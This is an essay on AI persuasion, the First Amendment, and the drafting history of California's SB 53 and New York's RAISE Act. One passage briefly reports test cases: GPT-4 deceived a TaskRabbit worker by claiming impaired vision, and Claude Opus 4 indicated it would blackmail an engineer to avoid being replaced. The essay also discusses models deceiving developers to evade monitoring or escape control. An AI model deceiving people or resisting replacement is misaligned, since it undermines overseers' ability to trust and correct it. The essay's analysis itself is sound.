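# Free speech and the absence of AI persuasion from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

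## What the two laws cover and how the First Amendment limits them

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the first two American state laws aimed at catastrophes that very powerful AI models might cause. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and New York amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Both laws require developers of the largest models to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", which both define with the same short list of dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out by itself, and a model that escapes human control.

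The list includes neither persuasion nor manipulation. A model that could talk large numbers of people into a false belief or a changed vote would trigger no duty under either law unless it also did one of the listed things. In July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) described a widespread fear among academics, policymakers and technologists that AI would soon have substantial persuasive influence over people. One possible explanation for the omission is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Much speech exists to persuade, and American courts are hostile to laws that treat successful persuasion as a harm.

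### What the laws require

The laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" developers, those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, have heavier duties. Under the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company determines whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, when it brings in outside evaluators and how it protects the model from theft. With each new model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must publish a less detailed report on matters such as the model's intended uses.

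Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If someone's life is in imminent danger, they must report to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical in the two states and gives January 2027 as the start of enforcement in New York. Neither law bans any particular kind of model output.

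A risk counts as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

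The laws cover deception only in limited cases. Theft includes theft by false pretense, so they would cover a billion-dollar swindle that a model ran on its own. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also trigger an incident report if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. But the laws would not cover a model that changed how a million people voted, because a changed vote is neither an injury nor a loss of property.

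### How well AI persuades

Persuasion risk is the risk that an AI system changes people's beliefs or actions at a scale, or by means, that cause serious harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons the listener can examine, from manipulation, which gets around the listener's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. In its experiments with 10,101 people in three countries, a model could change beliefs and behavior when told to, but the number of manipulative moves it made did not consistently predict how often it succeeded.

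The large experiments mostly measure persuasion in general. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about political issues, 707 in all, and rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The average persuasive setup moved people 9.4 points compared with a control group. They estimated that a model with every setting chosen to maximize persuasion would move people 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Filling the conversation with checkable claims accounted for most of the effect, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. In the most persuasive setups, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

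Opinions about candidates move less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarizes an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans talked with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support shifted by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Smithsonian magazine reported a shift of around ten points in Canada and Poland.

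Two studies from 2026 make the risk look larger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 conversations. The models beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, and were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, which suggests that it came from how much the AI could write. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested AI's effect on the behavior of 14,779 people. A short conversation raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment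 and 19.7 in another. The setups that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, so attitude studies may be a poor guide to what people will do.

All of these researchers paid people to sit through a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary life. They built a chatbot, let 3,160 Americans get used to it for four weeks, and then for eight weeks had it covertly argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, which is almost nothing. A single open attempt to persuade another group at the end moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no version of the policy question.

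The covert version failed largely because it had few opportunities to persuade. The researchers added features to steer users toward economic topics, but 40% of the treated users still never saw the subject mentioned. This is the best evidence available on persuasion in everyday use, though it covers one policy and one fairly cautious set of instructions.

AI can be very persuasive once someone is in conversation with it, though nobody has yet shown that this produces harm at scale. A legislature could reasonably want companies to keep measuring it. But persuasion fits badly into a law like SB 53, which covers models according to the computing power used to train them, and that is a reason to leave it out that is unrelated to free speech. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, trained with less than a hundredth of the computing power that the two laws use as their threshold, and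 had a second model pick its most persuasive replies. With that help, the small model was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's much larger model.

### The rules on speech

The First Amendment binds governments, so an AI company that stops its model from writing campaign material raises no constitutional question. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) explains that restrictions by private entities usually fall outside the amendment. The amendment does apply to a state law about the same material, and whether that law survives a challenge depends mostly on how a court classifies it.

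A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message. The town of Gilbert, Arizona, allowed political signs to be bigger and stay up longer than signs giving directions to a church service. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny because the town's code sorted signs by their message, even though the town was not hostile to the church. Strict scrutiny requires the government to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which Gilbert could not do and few governments can. Courts are even more suspicious of viewpoint discrimination, such as a law that allows signs praising the mayor but bans signs criticizing the mayor.

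Compelled speech is speech that the government orders someone to make. The classic example is a compulsory flag salute in school, but a report that a company must publish also counts. *The Law of Compelled Speech*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, treats compelled speech as presumptively unconstitutional unless the compulsion passes strict scrutiny or a similar test. The reason, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, is that an order to say something specific dictates the content of speech, so courts usually class it as content-based.

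Businesses get less protection when they advertise or sell. Courts judge restrictions on commercial speech by the *Central Hudson* test, named after a 1980 case in which New York had banned an electric utility from promoting the use of electricity. The state must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. New York's interest in saving energy was substantial and the ban advanced it, but the Supreme Court struck the ban down because it also covered advertising for products that would have saved energy.

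The most lenient test, *Zauderer*, comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. Ohio could require the ads to mention that clients who lost might still owe court costs. A required commercial disclosure passes if it is purely factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome. Sokhansanj and Arnold give a newer example, a city's rule that shops warn customers about carrying a cell phone in a pocket, which a federal appeals court upheld in 2019.

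Later decisions have made the "uncontroversial" requirement harder to meet. Courts have struck down required cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagree about the danger. Judges also disagree about whether *Zauderer* applies beyond its original purpose of preventing misleading advertising. A required warning about political persuasion would have a poor chance of being upheld, because people dispute both how large the effect is and which kinds of influence are improper.

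### Why persuasion is a hard target

In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred drug company sales representatives from using pharmacy records of each doctor's prescriptions to tailor their pitches. The law let researchers, journalists and insurers use the same data. Part of its purpose was to keep doctors from being talked into prescribing expensive brand-name drugs. The majority reasoned that if marketing changes what doctors prescribe, it does so because doctors find it persuasive, and "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it."

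That sentence is a serious obstacle for anyone drafting a law on persuasive AI. Vermont had made an argument similar to the one now made about AI. It said that the sales representatives had an informational advantage over the doctors they targeted, and that some doctors complained of "underhanded" tactics meant to subvert their decisions. The Court answered that doctors who disliked the visits could decline them.

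*Sorrell* does not settle every case, though. The Court left room for "circumstances far from those presented here". It was also discussing honest speech. The passage that Davis Wright Tremaine (2011), a law firm, quotes from the decision refers to truthful advertising that does not mislead. And the answer about declining a visit works poorly for covert influence of the kind Velez and colleagues tested, where users did not know that anyone was trying to persuade them. A law limited to hidden or deceptive methods would be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a law against persuasiveness.

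*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which the Court cited in *Sorrell*, also limits how states can regulate persuasion. Ohio convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, of advocating violence as a means of political reform after he talked at a filmed rally about possible "revengeance" against the government. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when the speaker aims to incite imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. A model urging a crowd to storm a building might meet that test, but one that makes users more sympathetic to political violence over several months almost certainly would not, because the harm would not be imminent.

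The First Amendment protects many false statements. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, was prosecuted under a federal statute for falsely claiming to have won the Medal of Honor. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the statute and rejected the idea that statements fall outside the First Amendment simply because they are false. The government can still punish fraud, defamation and perjury, because those involve a recognized injury as well as a lie. A chatbot that tells voters something untrue about a tax plan usually commits none of these.

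In the experiments, most of AI's measured persuasive power comes from supplying a lot of information, much of it accurate. This is awkward for regulators because, under these cases, the Constitution protects that kind of speech most firmly. Manipulation is legally easier to regulate, but there is less evidence measuring its effects.

### Restricting, reporting and naming

A law can restrict persuasive output, for example by forbidding a model to argue for candidates. It can require the company to report on that output without restricting it. Or it can name persuasion as a danger and require nothing. These approaches carry very different constitutional risks, but arguments about "regulating AI speech" often fail to distinguish them.

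A restriction on political persuasion by chatbots would be content-based, so a court would most likely apply strict scrutiny. The state would need evidence of serious harm and a reason why milder measures would not work. Opponents of the restriction could currently cite both the result of Velez and colleagues and their argument that users notice open persuasion, the kind that works, and may leave because of it.

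SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mostly reporting laws, so adding persuasion to their list would have raised a question of compelled speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold, who discuss both laws, think that AI transparency requirements can survive a First Amendment challenge, and advise legislators to require facts about a product rather than judgments on contested issues. By that standard, a duty to publish the results of a persuasion test, such as the number of participants and how far their opinions moved, would be safer than a duty to say whether the model endangers democracy. But these laws already require judgment as well as facts, because developers must set thresholds for unacceptable capability and explain their mitigations. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has already blocked two other California laws that required companies to report on harmful content.

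A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If that framework had to cover persuasion, the company would have to describe how it mitigates the risk, and the obvious mitigation is to make the model less persuasive. A challenger could also argue, then, that the state was indirectly imposing a restriction it could not impose directly. The state could reply that the company chooses its own thresholds and mitigations, which is a fair answer but not certain to win.

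Naming a risk in a law is much easier than regulating it. SB 53 opens with findings, including that advanced AI might pose catastrophic risks "including artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control." The findings impose no duties, so a clause there about mass manipulation would not have compelled any company to say anything or restricted any output.

The Supreme Court's *Meese v. Keene* (1987) suggests that the government may go further than that. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain. The Justice Department had classified the films as "political propaganda" under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a federal law on people who work for foreign governments. Keene argued that showing films with that label would hurt him politically, and cited a Gallup poll in which 49.1% of respondents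 said they would be less inclined to vote for a candidate who did so. The justices accepted that this injury was enough to let him sue, but ruled against him by five votes to three.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, reasoned that the statute defined "political propaganda" broadly and neutrally, covering accurate advocacy as well as lies, and that courts owe some respect to a legislature's choice of its own terms. More importantly, the law did not stop Keene from showing the films or from telling the audience whatever he liked about them. It required disclosures that would help viewers judge what they were watching. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting with two colleagues, thought this reasoning unrealistic. He wrote that people hear "propaganda" as an accusation, and that an official accusation discourages speech however the statute defines the word.

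Blackmun probably had the better account of how people react to the word, and Congress replaced it with "informational materials" in 1995, but the majority's rule is still the law. If the government may attach an unflattering term to particular films, it can very likely include "persuasion" in a general list of risks that singles out no one's message. *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), which Blackmun cited, shows the limits. The Court struck down a Rhode Island scheme in which a commission named objectionable books, because the naming worked as a threat to suppress them. SB 53 also attaches duties to the risks named on its operative list, so *Meese* protects a bare mention of persuasion better than it protects a new reporting requirement.

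Stevens's faith in disclosure also needs qualifying. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which AI-written policy messages moved readers by 9.74 points on average, and telling readers that an AI was the author made no significant difference. A label that does not weaken the message is a light burden on the speaker, but a state that wants to reduce persuasion would struggle to show that the label directly advances that aim, as *Central Hudson* requires.

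### Whether AI output is speech at all

The discussion of restrictions so far assumes that a chatbot's answers are speech under the First Amendment. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that they generally are. They attributed the rights not to the software but to the users who write with its help, the listeners who want its answers and, at least arguably, the company that shaped it. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the advocacy group TechFreedom, makes a similar case. It relies on the right to receive information and on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as protected editorial judgment. Barthold argues that choosing training data and setting guardrails are expressive choices of the same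 sort.

Peter Salib took the other side in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). Salib argued that when a model answers a question, no one with First Amendment rights communicates anything. The model has no rights, and the user did not write the answer and may not agree with it. The developer built a system that can produce nearly any statement and its opposite, but never thought of the answer itself, so it is no more the developer's speech than a child's remarks are the parents'. Salib feared that full protection would invalidate safety laws that would require companies to keep models from helping with pandemics or cyberattacks. On this view, outputs would still get the weaker protection that covers tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers.

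Salib's argument about developers seems to be his strongest. Developers make a real choice when they train a model to be polite and careful, but that is very different from choosing the sentence a particular user reads. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in her separate opinion in *Moody*, writing that handing content decisions to AI might weaken their link to a person's expressive choice.

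The argument about listeners is harder for Salib to answer. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee asked for it. The decision rested on the American addressee's rights, regardless of the foreign sender's. Salib can reply that the propaganda still had a human author, and that courts need not apply the strictest test to protect a right to listen. That may be right, but a state that blocks a chatbot's answers because they are too convincing is interfering with what citizens may read, and judges are likely to take that into account.

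Critics of First Amendment protection for AI output also warn that if every output is speech, companies could use the Constitution to escape product liability and consumer protection law. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, answers that protected speakers can still face liability, and that the right questions are what a regulation tries to do and how enforcing it would affect speech. The law already treats newspapers this way, since they can be held liable for defamation and still keep their First Amendment protection.

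Courts have not settled whether AI output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge was "not prepared to hold" that one chatbot's output was (Mintz, 2025), and the case ended in a settlement (Lyons, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, 2026). A legislator drafting a restriction on persuasive output has to plan for either answer.

This dispute has limited bearing on laws like SB 53. The reports that SB 53 requires are written by people at a company, in the company's name, about its own product, so they are the company's speech even if its model's output is not speech. If courts accepted Salib's view, it would be easier to restrict what a model tells voters and harder to argue that a reporting duty indirectly suppresses protected output. But a required report on persuasion would still be compelled speech.

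## How California's list of catastrophic risks was written

Most of SB 53's list comes from SB 1047, a bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have made developers of very large models guard against "critical harm" and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They reported in June 2025, Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow their recommendations, and the legislature passed it that September. The list of dangers changed several times during this process. None of the versions that the Assembly's privacy committee analyzed included persuasion or manipulation, although the committee's staff described the danger at length.

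### The list in SB 1047

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analyzed SB 1047 in June 2024 and printed both the bill's current list of harms and the committee's proposed replacement. Under the current version, a model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to cause one of four kinds of harm much more easily than they could without it. The first three were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the same amount of damage from crimes that a model committed autonomously. The fourth was any other grave threat to public safety and security of comparable severity. The committee's version renamed these "critical harms" and also covered cyberattacks and autonomous crimes that caused mass casualties.

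The fourth item covered other grave harms of comparable severity, which left the list open-ended. If a manipulation campaign had ended in mass violence, the state could have argued that this item applied. That argument would have been difficult because courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. But the bill would also have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office that could issue guidance on preventing critical harms, which would have given regulators some room to address new dangers. SB 53 has neither the open-ended item nor the office.

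The committee staff's 2024 analysis begins with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies named entrenched inequality, "manipulation and misinformation" and loss of control as serious risks. The staff then praised the amended bill as a strong framework for dealing with loss of control, but did not claim that it dealt with the other two risks.

The committee's version also introduced the exclusion for public information that SB 53 later adopted in a modified form. Under the older wording, a harm counted only if it would have been significantly harder to cause without the model. The staff pointed out that this might exempt a robot that stabbed many people, since its maker could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the sponsors explained that they had only meant to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee limited the exclusion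 to publicly accessible information.

The staff called the new wording imperfect as well, because it ignored the possibility that another AI had written the information found online. SB 53 closes that gap by requiring a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). The staff also objected that AI would in effect inherit the internet's protections under Section 230, the federal statute that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. This objection is the closest the committee's analyses come to the law of online speech, and the staff's concern was that the bill would shield AI output too much.

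### The working group report

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. The long passage of the message that the committee later reprinted contains nothing about speech.

The experts he appointed published their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on June 17, 2025. The report took its catalog of risks from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The catalog lists "manipulation of public opinion via disinformation" as a malicious use of AI, alongside scams, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical attacks.

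They then divided the risks by the strength of the evidence. They found clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual imagery made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations. The evidence was unclear but growing for large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. They put manipulation in neither group and did not explain why. They may have left it out for brevity, since they called this part a very succinct summary and said that their report did not cover every way of misusing AI.

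The omission mattered because Wiener and the bill's sponsors (the organizations that formally backed it from the start) relied on the second group. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reprinted a statement in which Wiener's office quoted the report on the growing evidence of severe harm from "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". The Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill with Encode and Economic Security California Action, quoted the same words in its letter of support and called these dangers "the risks that SB 53 aims to address and gather more evidence about". The Secure AI Project replaced the report's mention of effects on jobs with an ellipsis, but manipulation was already missing from the group. The legislature then repeated the remaining dangers in SB 53's opening findings.

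However, the report mainly gave official support to a list that already existed. SB 1047 had covered weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crime a year earlier. SB 53 added one item to the June 2024 list, a model that evades its developer's or user's control, which matches the report's "loss of control".

At least one person who reviewed a draft of the report knew the free speech question well. Peter Salib had argued in 2024 that AI output is not protected speech. His review does not show that anyone asked him about persuasion.

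### From "dangerous capability" to "catastrophic risk"

In July 2025, SB 53 defined a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of very large harm involving a "dangerous capability", which it defined separately (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The bill listed four such capabilities: helping with weapons, conducting or assisting in cyberattacks, committing certain crimes with limited human intervention, and evading control. None of them concerned influence over what people believe. The bill had never had a persuasion category, so legislators did not remove one when they merged the two definitions in September.

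On September 11, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analyzed the bill again, in the form that became law. The table compares the versions.

| | SB 1047, June 2024 (as the committee proposed) | SB 53, July 2025 (before committee amendments) | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level help with creating or releasing one | Same as July |
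| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Conducting or assisting in any cyberattack | Cyberattacks by a model with no meaningful human oversight |
| Crimes by a model | Serious or violent felonies committed autonomously | Extortion, theft (including by deception) and serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft (including by false pretense), with no meaningful human oversight |
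| Loss of control | No separate item | Evading the developer or user | Same as July |
| Other dangers | Other grave harms of comparable severity | None | None |
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and crimes, $500 million | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion |
| Number of events | For cyberattacks, one incident or several related ones | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
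| Public information | Excluded | Not excluded | Excluded if a similar form exists outside foundation models |

Most of the changes between July and September narrowed the bill, and the committee's staff wrote that legislators made them to address opponents' concerns. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and a group of technology trade associations had asked for a definition that left out blackmail, theft by deception, publicly available data, cyber threats and harms that a model did not materially contribute to. They also complained that the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" made the definition far too broad. By September the bill had the exclusions for public information and immaterial contributions, the single-incident rule and a narrower item on cyberattacks.

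Opponents wanted fraud taken off the list, saying that the bill should concentrate on risks unique to advanced AI. Fraud stayed, though "theft by deception" was changed to "theft by false pretense", and so did extortion. Because fraud works by deceiving people, this was the closest the opponents came to the subject of persuasion. They did not argue that regulating deception would threaten free speech.

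Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to change which companies the law covers. Wiener had already lost one bill to a veto, and a new category of risk would have given opponents something else to attack. He therefore had a political reason to leave persuasion out, independent of the First Amendment.

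### Where persuasion fits the final definition

The final definition, as AGORA reproduces it, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to the listed harm. Persuasion can help bring about each listed danger.

The weapons item requires expert-level assistance, so a model that talked a biologist into releasing a pathogen would meet it only if the model also gave the biologist expert help.

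The item on autonomous conduct covers the most manipulation because it includes fraud, which relies on deceiving victims, and extortion, which relies on threatening them. But the model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who chooses the victims and checks the chatbot's messages is providing oversight, so the item would probably not cover such fraud, however large the losses. According to the committee's September analysis, a fall in the value of shares does not count as a loss of property. If a model spread a false rumor that cut a company's market value by $5 billion, the harm would therefore not qualify as property loss.

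Manipulation can also help a model escape control, and the committee's staff gave examples under that heading. In one test, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out, and told the worker it was a person with impaired vision. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

### What the thresholds would do to a persuasion category

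Even if the drafters had added a fourth item, such as "manipulating people on a large scale", and changed nothing else, election manipulation would almost never have qualified as a catastrophic risk, because changed votes do not count as harm under the definition.

Health advice shows how the other limits would work. If a model talked 100,000 patients out of a treatment that saves one patient in every thousand, about 100 people would die, twice the threshold. The state would not have to identify those people, because the definition requires only a risk of death. But the deaths would come from 100,000 separate conversations over months or years, which are hard to call a single incident. The July wording would have fitted much better, because a long campaign of persuasion is a natural example of a "scheme" or "course of conduct".

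The exclusion for public information would further narrow the law's coverage of AI persuasion. Many of the checkable claims that make AI persuasive are already on the internet, so a developer could argue that any resulting harm came from publicly accessible information. The developer would have a weaker argument for excluding falsehoods that the model invented, or trust that it built with a user over months, because neither exists elsewhere "in a substantially similar form".

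Adding persuasion to the list would therefore have achieved little by itself. The drafters would also have needed a different measure of harm, such as the number of people deceived or the effect on an election. Legislators would then have had to decide which changes in people's beliefs count as damage, which is risky under the First Amendment. Counting deaths and dollars avoids this problem, but there is no sign that anyone chose those measures for that reason. SB 1047 used similar ones, and they are the obvious way to measure a catastrophe.

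### What the committee's staff wrote about persuasion

The September 2025 analysis discusses the risks of frontier models, starting with malicious uses. It puts persuasion first among these, ahead of cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. The staff wrote that generative AI can be "a potent force for creating and spreading propaganda and misinformation." They noted that people had already tried to influence elections with deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video), citing robocalls in New Hampshire that imitated President Joe Biden.

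They also cited a 2024 randomized trial by Salvi and colleagues as evidence that chatbots can be more persuasive than people, particularly when given personal information about the listener. They worried that users who form close bonds with flattering chatbots would be easily swayed by the message of "a handful of powerful actors."

Their other main example was a secret experiment on Reddit, in which researchers used chatbots posing as real people to try to change users' minds on contentious topics. One bot claimed to be a Black man and criticized the Black Lives Matter movement. The staff warned that such exploitation at scale "could undermine democratic institutions." They quoted Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who feared that people's beliefs might come to depend almost entirely on which AI systems they talked to most.

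Parts of this warning are poorly supported. The staff wrote that chatbots make up 50% of all internet activity, but the title of the Forbes article they cited refers to bots, a much broader group of automated programs. Hackenburg and colleagues also found in larger experiments that tailoring an argument to the listener makes it only slightly more persuasive. But the staff clearly took the danger seriously, and they had included the same passage in the July analysis. Legislators thus had this warning before they rewrote the definition of catastrophic risk in July and again in September, and they did not add persuasion either time.

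Some supporters of this kind of law also worried about persuasion. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's organization, co-sponsored SB 1047, which did not name persuasion either. People who believed that AI could seriously distort public opinion were evidently willing to back a law about other dangers, so ignorance of the risk is a poor explanation for the omission.

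### The reason given for the bill's scope

The staff did explain how the bill's scope was chosen. Bommasani and colleagues had advised policymakers to consider marginal risk, the danger an AI model adds beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. In the September analysis, the staff applied this advice to the bill's list and concluded that every item was a capability that "would have required expert-level knowledge" before frontier models existed. For instance, a search engine can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model might guide that person through making a new one.

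This reason does not fit the list very well, because murder, assault, extortion and theft have never required an expert. Frontier models add the ability to commit those crimes without a person directing them, which the staff did mention. But the staff also wrote that frontier models could "deceive users" in ways that earlier technologies could not, yet the bill covers such deception only when it leads to one of the listed harms.

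The test also does not clearly exclude persuasion. A search engine cannot answer a reader's objections one after another, and persuading thousands of people individually used to require thousands of persuaders. Legislators in 2025 did not yet have the experiments that compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers, but they did have the trial that their own staff cited.

The staff explained why the listed dangers belonged on the list but never gave a reason for omitting persuasion. A legislator could reasonably have concluded that AI adds less to the danger of propaganda than to the danger of a homemade pathogen. Propaganda is ancient, and broadcasters, advertisers and social media companies already reach enormous audiences without frontier models. The tiny effect of covert persuasion that Velez and colleagues later found supports that view.

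The kind of harm involved explains more convincingly than weak evidence why the list includes loss of control but not persuasion. Loss of control could plausibly kill people in one incident, and a shift in public opinion usually would not. Loss of control made the list even though the staff put it among the "less-established risks", together with widespread social harms caused by malicious actors. They counted deepfakes among the risks that had already had real-world effects.

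### Silence about free speech

The September analysis does not discuss the First Amendment. It reprints a letter in which the Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to the revenue threshold, the treatment of companies that modify other companies' models, the protection of trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the penalties. The letter contains no free speech objection.

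Wiener's statement in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses document justifies the bill by citing the working group's report, as does the Secure AI Project's letter. Neither mentions free speech. The letter adds that companies had already made voluntary commitments on these risks, which suggests that company safety policies also influenced the list.

The opponents had chances to raise free speech. In July, according to the committee's analysis, the trade group Chamber of Progress complained of "forced transparency", which could easily have led to a compelled speech argument. Instead, the group argued that publishing so much detail would help competitors and malicious actors. The Chamber of Commerce objected to the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban restricts what a company may say on a particular subject, but the Chamber asked only that it be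 limited to intentional or reckless statements. Legislators later exempted statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

This silence is some evidence that the industry groups did not see a serious First Amendment problem in SB 53's reporting duties as written. The groups had good lawyers and plenty of reason to use any argument that might work, and the Ninth Circuit had by then blocked two other California reporting laws. But they may have been saving the argument for court, or have thought it unlikely to persuade legislators who wanted a bill.

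The silence in these documents is much weaker evidence of why persuasion is missing. Legislative staff describe what a bill contains and the disputes about it, but they seldom list ideas its author considered and dropped. The documents would probably look the same whether a lawyer had told Wiener in early 2025 that a persuasion category would invite a lawsuit or nobody had ever proposed one. A legislator worried about a lawsuit would also have had a reason to keep that worry out of the record, because challengers can quote a legislature's stated motives in court.

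The timing of the votes also limits the evidence. The Senate Judiciary Committee, where constitutional questions would naturally come up, approved SB 53 by 13 votes to 0 in April 2025. The Assembly added the reporting duties after the bill left the Senate, so the committee had no such duties to review under the First Amendment.

The drafters had reason to think about free speech, because California's laws on election deepfakes were already losing in federal court while the legislature worked on SB 53. But the claim that those rulings shaped the list is an inference. The documents show that Wiener carried the list over from his previous bill, that the working group's report supported it, and that legislators narrowed it under pressure from industry. Those causes alone could have kept persuasion off the list.

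The law's review process is unlikely to add persuasion to the list of catastrophic risks. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply. AGORA's text of the law shows that the department is not required to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", so strong new evidence of harm from AI persuasion would not oblige it to recommend adding persuasion. California's legislature would have to pass another law to do that, and New York, which adopted the same definition, would have to amend its own law.

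## How New York came to use the same list

New York uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, but its legislature first passed a definition of its own. That earlier definition also left out persuasion, and it shows more about what New York's drafters intended.

### The definition New York wrote first

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* dates the Assembly bill to March 5, 2025, and Gounardes introduced the Senate's copy on March 27. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first Senate text, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear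 weapon, or from the model acting with "limited human intervention" and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Legislators amended the bill twice in early June and passed it on June 12. They removed the independent audits and the whistleblower protections and narrowed the definition. In the text the State Senate passed, the model had to act with "no meaningful human intervention". When a person used the model to do the damage, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the developer could have foreseen and prevented it.

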